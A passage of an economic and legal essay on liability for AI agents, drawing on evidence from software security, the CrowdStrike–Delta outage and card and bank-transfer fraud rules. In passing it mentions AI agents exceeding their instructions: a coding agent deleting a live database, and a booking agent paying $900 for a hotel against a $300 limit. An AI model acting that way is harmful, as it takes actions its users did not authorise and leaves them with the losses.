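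Suppose that, in the worked example, strict liability leads the developer to add the undo feature when negligence liability did not. Society saves $0.4 million a year, and the developer now insures the remaining $1.0 million of harm. Strict liability is still worthwhile if the insurance costs 30 cents to run for each dollar of harm it covers, but not if it costs 50 cents. Geistfeld's objection is strongest for injuries that health insurance already covers, and much weaker for a lost database or a mistaken payment, which many victims haven't insured.

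### Models that anyone can download

A developer that releases its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't withdraw them or stop others from removing the safeguards, so holding it strictly liable can seem unfair. As a compromise, the ARCH Act makes the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by models that other people derive from the original.

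The developer chose to give up later control of the model by releasing the weights, so its lack of control isn't a reason to exempt it. Before release, it can test how easily people can remove the safeguards, and withhold the model if removing them is too easy. The Institute for Law & AI suggested to US senators that developers could also be strictly liable for malicious use of stolen weights, or have a duty to keep the weights secure. Liability for theft is easier to justify, since only the developer can protect its own servers.

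A better objection is that most of the benefit of a free model goes to people other than its developer. Suppose releasing a model would be worth $100 million to the public and $5 million to its developer, and would cause $20 million of expected harm. The release is clearly worthwhile, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would cancel it. A company that sells access could cover the harm by charging its users $20 million more. The ARCH Act avoids some of this problem by covering only catastrophes and only the largest developers, but those developers' free models are probably the most useful.

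### Ball's alternative

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, worries that liability could slow useful technology more generally. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball points to legal protections for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone masts, and argues that innovative technologies often have limited exposure to lawsuits. Software developers have mostly escaped such suits because careful programming is hard to define and their contracts disclaim responsibility.

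These examples are not enough to support Ball's argument, because governments may protect technologies that already look promising, and those technologies might have succeeded anyway. Measuring the effects of liability in industries such as aircraft and medicines would be a better way to find out whether it delays useful products.

Liability can also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a big judgment. But a start-up with $2 million in the bank can't lose more than $2 million, so strict liability without compulsory insurance may favour small companies. Compulsory insurance removes that advantage and could shut out a careful start-up that has no record to show an insurer.

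Ball doesn't think developers can simply defend the current position, because courts can extend liability without any new law. One compromise would protect developers that accept a central regulator, and another would protect those that follow the industry's best practices. Under the second, a company could still depart from those practices and rely on its insurance, so a start-up with a better idea could try it.

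Ball's more original proposal is to have AI systems negotiate a contract for each business customer. Teams of AI actuaries would estimate the risk of the task, and the developer might offer a florist generous compensation but take on much less of a hospital's risk. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims. For customers, this could work considerably better than today's standard terms. Developers would have a reason to make agents safe for florists, and hospitals would know the price of the risk they are taking.

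A reader replied that the main dispute is about strangers who have no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include compensation for them, but nobody at the negotiation would represent them, and both sides would save money by offering them less. Lawmakers could set a minimum, as Ball suggests they might to protect users. If the minimum were full compensation for strangers, the contract would amount to strict liability.

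Ball excludes catastrophes from the proposal and doubts that liability does much to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. As the example of the $50 billion developer shows, managers can do this rationally as well as carelessly. Weil's near-miss damages are meant to address the same problem by imposing costs that managers can't ignore. Ball would rely instead on technical standards, or on an industry-wide insurance scheme with government support like the one for nuclear power.

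### What happens to users' care

If the developer pays for all the harm, users have less reason to protect strangers from their agents. In the worked example, making the developer pay is still worthwhile, because society loses $0.1 million a year if users stop reviewing payments but $0.4 million a year if the developer leaves out the undo feature.

The proposals differ widely on how much liability users should bear. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable. That protects victims well, but a victim could demand the full amount from a user who had no way to prevent the harm. The ARCH Act exempts ordinary users and deployers from its strict liability but leaves them liable under other laws, so someone who runs an agent carelessly could still face a negligence claim. This seems about right for catastrophes, because few users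 could foresee one.

Pearson (2026) goes further and proposes shielding end users from all negligence claims, because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. That reasoning fits a user whose agent cancels a stranger's booking without being asked, but it fits much less well if the user ignored a clear warning. The shield would be especially risky alongside a law like the Illinois bill, because a stranger harmed by the carelessness of both a developer and a user could have nobody to sue.

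## Evidence from software security

For decades, software vendors have had the kind of protection from liability that AI developers now write into their contracts. Their behaviour is some of the best evidence of what sellers do when customers bear the losses.

### How licences left customers with the cost

A typical software licence provides the program "as is" and limits the vendor's liability to the price, and American courts usually enforce these terms. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a bug in a bidding program led a construction company to bid $1.95 million too little for a hospital project. The vendor knew about the bug and had already given some other customers a corrected version. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited damages to the price of the program. Almost nobody reads a licence before buying, so vendors have little to gain by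 offering better terms.

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson blamed weak security on incentives as much as on technology. The first vendor to reach a market could attract users and outside programmers, who would then find it expensive to leave. Strict security delayed the launch and got in the programmers' way, so the vendor added it later and left much of the work to users. Buyers couldn't tell secure programs from insecure ones, so they wouldn't pay more for security, much as in Akerlof's used-car market.

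*The Economics of Information Security* (2006), by Anderson and Tyler Moore, also discusses the harm that users do to strangers. It cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $20 to stop a virus from wrecking their own hard disk, but not to stop it from attacking somebody else.

In *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal (2005) model a vendor's cost from a published flaw as the cost of a patch plus λ times users' losses, where λ is again the fraction of those losses that the vendor bears. They cite estimates that a security fix costs $2,000 to $9,000 during testing and at least four to eight times as much after release.

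Suppose a vendor can fix a flaw for $5,000 before releasing a program or for $30,000 afterwards. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will find the flaw after release, in which case users lose $200,000 and the vendor has to fix it. Fixing the flaw before release avoids an average of $23,000 in later costs to society, but the vendor avoids only $3,000 plus λ times $20,000, where λ is the share of users' losses that the vendor bears. The vendor will therefore release the program with the flaw unless λ is at least 0.1.

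Researchers can measure how fast vendors fix flaws and how investors react to those flaws, but they can only infer whether liability would have made software safer, because vendors almost never sold ordinary software under full liability. Makers of aircraft and medical devices do face liability for the software inside them, and that software is generally more reliable. But regulators also check it and buyers pay much more for it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of liability.

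Microsoft's history is some evidence against the liability argument. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company then stopped much of its work on Windows for about two months to train programmers and look for flaws. No court had made Microsoft pay its customers for damage from internet worms. Customers' complaints and bad publicity were enough to prompt the change, but they came after Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft's web-server software in 2001, had done an estimated $2.1 billion of damage.

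### What publicity does to vendors

Since vendors rarely had to pay damages, security researchers tried publishing the flaws they found. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang measured the effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passed reports to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 2 per cent chance of releasing a patch each day, disclosure would raise this to almost 5 per cent and cut the average wait from 50 days to a little over 20.

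Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted data that the group had shared and questioned whether disclosure speeds up patches. A simple plot can make private reporting look faster than it is if researchers tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix those first anyway. The 2010 study is more convincing because it took severity into account, but it couldn't account for every reason someone might have had for going public. Even if disclosure speeds up patches, it also informs attackers, and a vendor that patches quickly hasn't necessarily written safer code.

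Telang and Wattal studied how investors reacted to 146 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 listed vendors over more than five years. They compared each vendor's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements. The average vendor lost about 0.6 per cent of its value, or $0.86 billion, on the day of the announcement. The fall was 0.8 percentage points larger if the vendor had no patch ready. Severe flaws and flaws that exposed confidential data also led to larger falls. The version published in 2007 found bigger losses for small vendors and in competitive markets, which would make sense if customers there can leave more easily.

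This is good evidence that λ wasn't zero for software, but it doesn't show how large λ was, because the study didn't measure users' losses. The dollar figure mostly reflects very large companies such as Microsoft. The sample came from newspapers and industry sources such as CERT, so flaws that attracted little attention probably cost vendors less. Vendors can also limit the fall either by having fewer flaws or by keeping a flaw quiet until the patch is ready.

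Insurers sometimes added to the pressure on software vendors. Telang and Wattal mention a cyber insurer, J.S. Wurzler, that charged companies more if they used Windows NT. This is an exception to Hanson and Logue's point that buyers' insurers rarely adjust premiums based on which products the buyers choose.

Similar publicity could make developers of AI agents fix problems faster, although tracing an incident to an agent is often harder than tracing a flaw to a named program.

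### When users don't install the patch

A patch protects only the people who install it, and an unpatched computer can spread an attack to others. In the early 2000s, eWeek's *Security Quandary* described Microsoft's hope of delivering urgent patches automatically, faster than a virus could spread. Richard Clarke, then the White House's cybersecurity chief, thought vendors and users should share liability.

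Suppose a patch costs a company $100 in testing and downtime. Without it, the company expects to lose $60 to attacks, and its infected computers will do $90 of damage to others. Society gains $50 if the company installs the patch, but the company loses $40, so it doesn't. If the vendor had to refund the company's $60 loss, the company would have even less reason to install the patch. If the vendor instead paid half the cost of installing it, the company would spend $50 to save $60, so it would install the patch.

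August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, analyse this choice in a mathematical model. They compare three policies, which *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* defines:

- Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users, fully or partly, for damage from zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch exists.
- Under patch liability, the vendor pays users' patching costs when someone discovers a flaw before attackers exploit it.
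- Under a security standard, the government sets a level of security that the vendor must reach during development.

In the short run, the program is already written, so liability can't make it more secure. August and Tunca find that loss liability isn't useful in this case, but patch liability can help if patching is expensive and zero-day attacks are unlikely, or if patching is cheap and zero-day attacks are likely. In the long run, the vendor can also invest in reducing flaws, which changes the results.

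| Policy in the long run | Zero-day attacks are unlikely | Zero-day attacks are likely |
|---|---|---|
| Loss liability | Can increase security spending and benefit society | Ineffective |
| Patch liability | Paying the full cost can be best | Paying part of the cost works best if patching is fairly cheap, but patch liability fails if it is expensive |
| Security standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Less effective than partial patch liability if patching is fairly cheap |

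Loss liability fails when zero-day attacks are likely, even though that is when users most need protection. This may be because a promise of compensation attracts customers who wouldn't otherwise have bought the program and who won't patch it. Each extra unpatched computer makes attacks worse for everyone else. Blanket liability that also covered attacks after the patch came out would add the problem in the $100 example, because the vendor would pay for damage that users could have prevented.

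This is a serious objection to making vendors pay for all losses, but it applies to only some AI agents. When an agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can replace a faulty model for every user at once. Users don't have to install anything, so compensating them can't discourage patching. The objection is much stronger for agent software that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw, and for downloaded models. In those cases, making the developer pay only until a reasonable time after it releases a fix would give the developer a reason to release one and users a reason to install it.

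### CrowdStrike and Delta

Automatic updates create a different risk. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches for attacks, and more than 8 million Windows computers crashed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, affecting about 1.3 million people, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Gizmodo reported that Delta claimed a loss of $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel.

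Delta sued in a Georgia state court that October, accusing CrowdStrike of releasing the update with hardly any testing and sending it to everyone at once instead of in stages (CRN, *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta continue with claims of computer trespass and gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. She noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error (The Star, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). She had to read Delta's allegations generously at this stage and hasn't decided whether they are true. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* focuses on the claims Delta lost, including product liability.

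CrowdStrike's contract with Delta caps damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer told The Register that the cap would keep any award to single-digit millions of dollars, if Delta won anything. Delta argues that the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence. No court has settled this, and the two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike filed its quarterly report in June 2026.

The answer greatly affects the developer's share, s. If the cap holds at $9 million, CrowdStrike pays less than 2 per cent of Delta's $500 million loss. If Delta had a one in four chance of proving gross negligence and recovering everything, the expected share would be about 26 per cent. An exception for gross negligence therefore gives a vendor a strong reason to avoid terrible mistakes, such as not testing at all, but a much weaker reason to take precautions that a court might see as merely sensible, such as releasing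 an update in stages.

The cap didn't bind passengers, who had signed nothing with CrowdStrike. But a federal court dismissed their class action in June 2025 because a 1978 law deregulating airlines blocks state-law claims related to airline services, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026, according to CrowdStrike's quarterly report. That law wouldn't protect the maker of an agent that emptied a stranger's bank account, but the case shows that third parties can lose even when no contract limits their claims.

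*Commitments and Contingencies*, a section of CrowdStrike's annual report, lists $60 million of expenses from the incident in the year to January 2025 and $118 million in the following year. CrowdStrike recorded another $18 million by the end of April 2026, bringing the total to $196 million after insurance. Much of this went to lawyers and other professionals, and settlement offers to customers were too small to matter to its accounts. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, about 4 per cent of which would equal CrowdStrike's expenses. CrowdStrike's total excludes lost sales and the concessions it made to keep customers.

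Some customers may have recovered more than the cap suggests. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* describes a court filing in which United Airlines' insurer refuses to pay, claiming that third parties have already fully compensated the airline, though the insurer has an obvious interest in making that claim.

CrowdStrike's shares fell 11 per cent on the day, far more than the average in Telang and Wattal's study. The company soon began releasing such updates in stages and giving customers more control over them, long before any court ruled against it. But most customers stayed, and the shares recovered within a year. Concern for its reputation was enough to make the company add an obvious safeguard, but only after a disaster.

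CrowdStrike says that Delta was partly to blame, because rival airlines recovered faster and Delta turned down CrowdStrike's help. This is a fair argument for leaving customers with some of the loss. Delta couldn't have prevented the crash, but its preparation affected how long its planes stayed on the ground. Full liability could also have cost CrowdStrike more than a year's revenue, so some limit may be reasonable when one mistake hits every customer on the same day. A faulty new version of a popular agent could also hit all its users at once, since they would have no more chance than Delta had to test it first.

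CrowdStrike does accept some liability voluntarily. It gives customers of Falcon Complete, a version of its software that its own staff run, a limited warranty that covers certain costs if hackers break in, and it has bought insurance against having to pay. The warranty applies to the product whose use CrowdStrike controls most closely, which suggests that developers who host agents could make similar promises.

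### The American plan to shift liability to vendors

In March 2023, the Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* proposed moving liability from users to vendors that fail to take reasonable precautions. It asked Congress for a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and set higher standards for software in high-risk uses. A safe harbour would protect companies that developed their software securely. The strategy's reasoning resembled the least-cost avoider argument.

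The hard part was deciding how much security is enough. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) found little agreement even on whether to use negligence or product liability, after many years of argument. It was also unclear whether the law should cover all software or only the riskiest.

Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) describes a 2024 proposal by the legal scholar Jim Dempsey for deciding when vendors are liable for software flaws. A vendor would always be liable for flaws it should easily have found, such as a default password that everyone knows. A safe harbour would cover flaws it couldn't reasonably have found, if it had followed a good development process. Courts would judge the rest. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, notes that clear rules avoid slow, case-by-case disputes that need expert witnesses.

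Something similar could work for agents. Deleting a live database without asking could go on the list of inexcusable faults, even if no one can explain why the model did it. But the middle group would be much larger than for ordinary software, because an agent's mistakes often depend on the exact wording of a request and may not recur when an expert tries to reproduce them.

Congress didn't enact the 2023 proposal. The Biden administration tried to use the government's buying power instead, and in January 2025 ordered federal suppliers to submit evidence that they developed software securely. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025. Fifteen months later, his Treasury secretary was calling for AI developers to be liable for what they build, but American vendors of ordinary software still rely on much the same licences as in 2000.

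### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has chosen a security standard, the third policy that August and Tunca consider. Its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and it applies in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The law enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
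| 11 December 2027 | All remaining duties, including secure design |

From December 2027, manufacturers must assess a product's security risks and sell it with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. They must also provide free security updates for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. Customers can't waive these duties in a licence. Manufacturers must already warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and send more detail within 72 hours. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

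A regulator can fine a developer even if no customer finds a lawyer, which is a big advantage where individual losses are small. If a required safeguard cost a small developer €600,000, a 4 per cent chance of a €15 million fine would be enough to justify it, even with s and λ both at zero. However, most manufacturers will assess their own products, so the chance of a fine depends on how often regulators check. The Act also doesn't compensate victims, who would have to rely on other laws, such as the revised Product Liability Directive.

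The Act covers an agent that people install on a laptop, and any of its maker's own servers that the agent needs to work. It probably doesn't cover an agent that people use only through a website. Because the Act concerns security, it might require a developer to stop hackers from taking over an agent, but not to stop the agent from paying the wrong hotel by mistake.

### The industry's objections

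No one can write software without flaws, and this is the most common objection to holding vendors liable. It is a reason not to hold them liable for every flaw, but they can still be held liable for careless ones. Vumetric compares vendors to restaurants, which are responsible for food poisoning even though none can remove every risk. *Bad Code*, Lawfare's series on software liability, goes further and argues that the difficulty of writing secure code is a reason for liability, since vendors won't do such difficult work unless they have to.

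Vendors also point out that a criminal usually does the damage. In *Information Security and Externalities*, Schneier agrees that the vendor shouldn't pay for everything, because the attacker, the person who wrote the attack tool and the network's owner all play a part. But he objects that the network's owner bears the entire cost. The vendors' argument is weaker for agents, since many of their accidents involve no attacker, as when PocketOS's coding agent deleted its database.

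The Washington Legal Foundation (2004), which campaigns for free markets, objected that vendors were already legally responsible for flaws and that lawsuits don't always improve products. The first point is weak, since the company in the Timberline case could recover only what it had paid for the program. The second is better, because customers so rarely win in court that nobody has shown, with evidence from software, that lawsuits make programs safer.

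According to The New Republic, the security expert Dan Geer has argued that users should bear the cost of the insecure code they run. The best reason for this is that users decide whether to patch, and their neglected computers hurt others. But many users couldn't keep up with the patches. eWeek's *Security* argued that it would be cheaper for vendors to write secure software than for customers to clean up thousands of systems.

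In a 2014 speech, Geer proposed making software vendors liable for any damage their programs did in normal use, unless they handed over the source code and let customers switch off any part they didn't want. Vendors who did so would owe no more than a refund. This rule is attractive for ordinary software because customers take on the risk only if they get the means to control it. It would work less well for AI agents. A developer could publish its model's weights and let users switch off the agent's tools, but nobody can read through the weights to find and remove whatever makes the model delete the wrong file.

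## Evidence from card and bank-transfer fraud

Payment fraud is a better test of the effects of liability than ordinary software, because courts, regulators and card companies have assigned the same kind of loss to customers, banks or shops, depending on the time and country.

### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

Around 1990, American banks had to refund a cash-machine withdrawal that a customer denied making, unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud. British banks had no such duty. Anderson, in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), traces the difference to an American case in which the court believed a customer over the bank's experts. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then introduced the refund rule. British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were mistaken or lying, or that a friend or relative must have taken the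 money.

Anderson later argued in his 2001 essay on security incentives that this had made British banks careless. He wrote that American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security.

The strongest evidence for this is how little the British banks knew about their own losses. They blamed customers because most disputed withdrawals happened near the customer's home or workplace, but thefts by staff at the local branch would produce the same pattern. Branches turned complainants away, so the banks had no central record that might have revealed the problem. In June 1992 the responsible minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. According to *How ATM fraud nearly brought down British banking*, more than 2,000 customers joined a lawsuit against the banks, and under that pressure the official figure rose in steps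 to one in 34,000, or about 88 a day. Anderson guessed that the rate was one in 10,000.

The evidence that American banks were more careful is much weaker. Anderson was working for the customers in the lawsuit, and his survey describes how frauds happened but doesn't compare the two countries' fraud rates. Many American banks were careless too. At least 1,000 of them processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 of their processing centres had bought security modules, devices that keep PINs secret even from a bank's own programmers.

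Anderson credits the refund duty with encouraging American banks to adopt cryptography and video cameras. Cameras make sense for a bank that has to prove who made a withdrawal. False claims seem to have cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. The comparison between American and British banks is decent evidence that a company investigates losses more carefully when it has to pay for them, but weak evidence that the refund duty reduced fraud. AI developers could overlook losses as the British banks did, since a developer that refunds nothing has little reason to count its agents' mistaken payments.

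### The American card liability shift of October 2015

Chip cards are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe, because the chip creates a new code for each purchase. But the chip helps only if the shop's terminal can read it. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card paid for counterfeit purchases in shops, so shops had little reason to buy new terminals. The card networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, then changed their rules to put the loss on whichever side lacked the technology.

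| | Shop has a chip terminal | Shop has no chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Card has a chip | Bank pays | Shop pays |
| Card has no chip | Bank pays | Bank pays |

A bank could now avoid some losses by issuing chip cards, and each new chip card gave shops more reason to replace their terminals. Suppose a shop takes $1 million a year from chip cards, and $9 of every $10,000 is counterfeit fraud. A chip terminal would save the shop up to $900 a year under the new rule, compared with nothing under the old one.

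Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found in 2025 that purchases using both a chip card and a chip terminal grew from under 5 per cent of in-person debit and credit card spending in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022. The rule probably caused much of this growth, but the theft of about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013 also gave banks and shops a reason to switch to chips.

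The effect on fraud was much smaller. The table shows counterfeit debit-card fraud per $10,000 of in-person spending, from Hayashi's 2025 figures and her 2026 update for the Kansas City Fed.

| Type of network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and similar networks | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 | $8.00 |
| Networks that began with cash machines, such as STAR | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 | $2.20 |

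In Australia and France, the figure was about $0.10 in 2021. American cards kept their magnetic stripes, so a criminal could copy the stripe onto a fake card with a broken chip, and the terminal would read the stripe instead. Visa and Mastercard also didn't require a PIN in the United States. On their type of network, fraud with lost or stolen cards tripled from $1.60 per $10,000 in 2015 to $4.80 in 2023.

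Early results had looked much better. Mastercard reported that counterfeit fraud costs fell by 54 per cent in a year at shops that had finished or nearly finished installing chip terminals, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016). But criminals could use their fake cards at other shops instead, so overall fraud may have fallen by much less.

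Fraudsters could also buy online, where the chip gives no protection because nobody inserts a card. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) note in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* that online fraud rates rose over the period they studied. Some of this increase was probably fraud moving out of shops, but online debit fraud had been rising since at least 2011, so the liability shift can't explain all of it. Total debit-card fraud grew from $7.80 per $10,000 in 2011 to $17.63 in 2023, according to Independent Banker's *Fed report* (2025).

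Making a party liable for fraud does little to reduce it if someone else controls the best safeguards. Shops are generally liable for online card fraud, and it still grew. They can check a buyer's details or refuse a suspicious order, but they can't redesign the card.

Customers' losses grew too, although the law limiting them didn't change. On Visa, Mastercard and similar networks, customers lost $2.50 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2021 and $3.30 in 2023. Hayashi suggests that people may have reported fraud later, or that banks may have become stricter about refunds. *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, a summary of Federal Reserve data by the Merchants Payments Coalition, a lobby group, says shops bore 49.9 per cent of debit fraud losses in 2023 and banks 28.3 per cent. That leaves customers with about a fifth of the losses, despite their legal right to a refund.

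### Britain's refund rule of October 2024

Better cards can't prevent authorised push payment scams, in which a criminal persuades someone to make a bank transfer themselves, perhaps by posing as their bank or selling goods that don't exist. British consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023.

The victim used to bear the loss unless their bank chose to help. Many large banks had joined a voluntary refund code, and in 2023 its members refunded 68 per cent of what their customers lost, while other firms refunded 17 per cent. The bank that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing.

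Since 7 October 2024, the victim's bank has had to refund most such transfers within five business days, and the bank that received the money has had to pay half of the refund. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank can deduct up to £100. It excludes international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

A bank can also refuse a refund if it shows that the customer was grossly negligent, which means far more careless than an ordinary person who falls for a convincing story. The customer must have ignored relevant warnings, delayed reporting the scam, withheld information or refused to let the police know. The bank can't use this exception, or deduct the £100, if a vulnerability made it materially harder for the customer to protect themselves.

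Splitting the refund gives both banks a reason to act. The victim's bank can question an unusual payment, and the receiving bank can check who is opening accounts and freeze suspicious money. But because each bank pays only half, it gains from a safeguard only if the safeguard prevents at least £2 of refunds for every £1 it costs. A bank that already refunded most victims might even have less reason to stop outgoing scams than before, since it now gets half the money back.

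Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the rule's first year with 2023. The value of scams fell by about 21 per cent. Refunds rose from 54 to 65 per cent of all losses, including those the rule doesn't cover, but banks paid out about the same in total because there was less fraud.

| Yearly effect of the policy | Estimate |
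|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | £73m |
| Extra spending on fraud prevention | £31m to £42m |
| Extra cost of claims, disputes and reporting | £13m to £14m |
| Net benefit | £17m to £29m |
| Net benefit if scams that take longer to report fell equally, and the policy caused the whole rise in international scams | −£4m to £8m |

The last row is a pessimistic case, because international scams might have grown even without the policy. But it shows that the policy's value, like that of chip cards, depends heavily on whether criminals stopped or moved elsewhere.

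Frontier had no control group, since the rule applied to every bank at once, so it relies partly on fraud having fallen most at the firms that had the most to lose. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut their rates by 52 to 94 per cent, while none of the five that had received the least cut theirs by more than 23 per cent. Some of that gap is probably chance, because a firm with an unusually bad year tends to improve anyway. The interviews are more convincing. One firm outside the voluntary code said its new liability led to a review by the chief executive, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" that followed. The firm added machine-learning checks and a way to hold risky payments, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

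From October 2023 the regulator also published the scam and refund records of the 14 largest banking groups. Banks used the figures to compare themselves, but Frontier found little sign that this changed how they prevented fraud, and no clear evidence that customers left the banks with poor records. This is useful evidence about λ because liability and publicity operated in the same market, and only liability had much effect. However, people may switch AI agents more readily than bank accounts.

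The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks rejected 3 per cent of claims in the first 18 months because the customer hadn't been careful enough, and 2 per cent in early 2026. The regulator concludes that people haven't become significantly less cautious.

The rejection rate is reassuring but weak evidence that refunds don't make customers careless. It measures how often banks use the exception, which banks told Frontier was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its cases on this ground, while others never did. More importantly, only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, and people can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of. A developer that advertised refunds for its agent's mistakes would provide a much tougher test. The Payment Systems Regulator planned to consult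 in December 2026 on several changes, possibly including clearer guidance on the exception (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

Banks complain that the rule doesn't cover the companies best placed to stop many scams. About 69 per cent of cases, or 30 per cent by value, begin on online platforms, which pay none of the refunds. This is a fair objection to making banks bear the whole loss, but not to moving the loss away from victims.

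The EU is moving more cautiously. A European Parliament committee backed new payment rules on 1 December 2026, with a final vote due on 14 December. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains that banks would have to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as the bank. That rule would not cover someone who paid a fake builder.

### When an AI agent makes the payment

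Payment law mostly deals with two kinds of payments, those made by the customer and those made by a thief. An AI agent creates a third kind. Suppose a user lets an agent pay for things and tells it to book a hotel room for at most $300, but it books a non-refundable one for $900. The hotel is honest, and the bank made the payment the agent requested.

Regulation E, the main American rule for debit cards and bank transfers, generally limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised payment to $50 or $500, depending on how quickly they report it. But according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, a payment is presumed to be authorised if the customer gave the agent the credentials to make it, even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended. The user would therefore probably have to pay for the hotel room. They could stop later payments from counting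 as authorised by telling the bank that the agent no longer had permission.

Some lawyers, however, warn that banks could end up paying for agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers (Dickinson Bradshaw, *New Reg E Liability*, 2026). That argument seems weak in the hotel room example, since the bank made no mistake. State of AI reports that no court has ruled on how the regulation applies to AI agents.

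Credit cards give the user a slightly better chance of getting the money back. The agent's payment counts as authorised because the agent appeared to have permission, but Goodwin notes that customers can dispute a purchase they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This might help someone who returns a laptop the agent shouldn't have ordered, but it is less likely to help with a hotel room that was available as described.

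European law does more to prevent the mistake. For most online payments, the customer has to approve the amount and the recipient, so they would normally see the higher price before paying. In effect, the law requires a confirmation step no matter who built the agent. Exceptions include some small payments and some that a shop takes under an earlier agreement. A customer who agreed to let a shop take a payment without knowing the exact amount can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. It is unclear whether an instruction to an agent counts as that kind of agreement.

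Britain's refund rule wouldn't cover the hotel room, because there was no scam. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a payment that a criminal's website tricked the agent into making, because the rule protects people whom a criminal deceives, and here the criminal has deceived only the software.

Most of these rules divide the loss among the user, the bank and the shop. The developer isn't part of the payment, so only its contract and general liability law determine its share. If the user wins a credit-card dispute, the hotel will usually lose the money, although it did nothing wrong and can't improve the agent. OpenAI instructs users in its terms to report payment errors to their bank, which can't improve the agent either.

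The card networks are better placed to involve developers because they can decide which agents may use their systems. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that the networks' private rules will determine how people dispute agents' payments long before courts or legislatures settle the question. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a programme that gives an approved agent a substitute card number whose use the user can restrict. That October, Visa added a way for shops to tell approved agents from other automated visitors. American Express launched Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026.

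These systems make it easier to show which agent paid, but a dispute also depends on what the user asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling disputed payments, advises shops to keep a signed record of the customer's consent for every order an agent places. It also says that no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK is written specifically for purchases by agents.

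The networks could build on such records by repeating their 2015 approach. They could require every agent's payment to carry a spending limit signed by the user, and make the developer pay whenever its agent exceeded the limit or sent no record. The developer would then owe $600 for the hotel room, and the user would still have a reason to set a sensible limit. But the rule would not cover a $250 booking in the wrong city. The history of chip cards suggests that developers would adopt the signed limit quickly and then have little reason to prevent the mistakes it doesn't catch.

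## Evidence from aircraft, medicines and cars

Card networks usually move fraud losses from one company to another, but in 1994 the US Congress moved losses from aircraft manufacturers to their customers. Economists later measured how those customers responded.

### What pilots did when they could no longer sue

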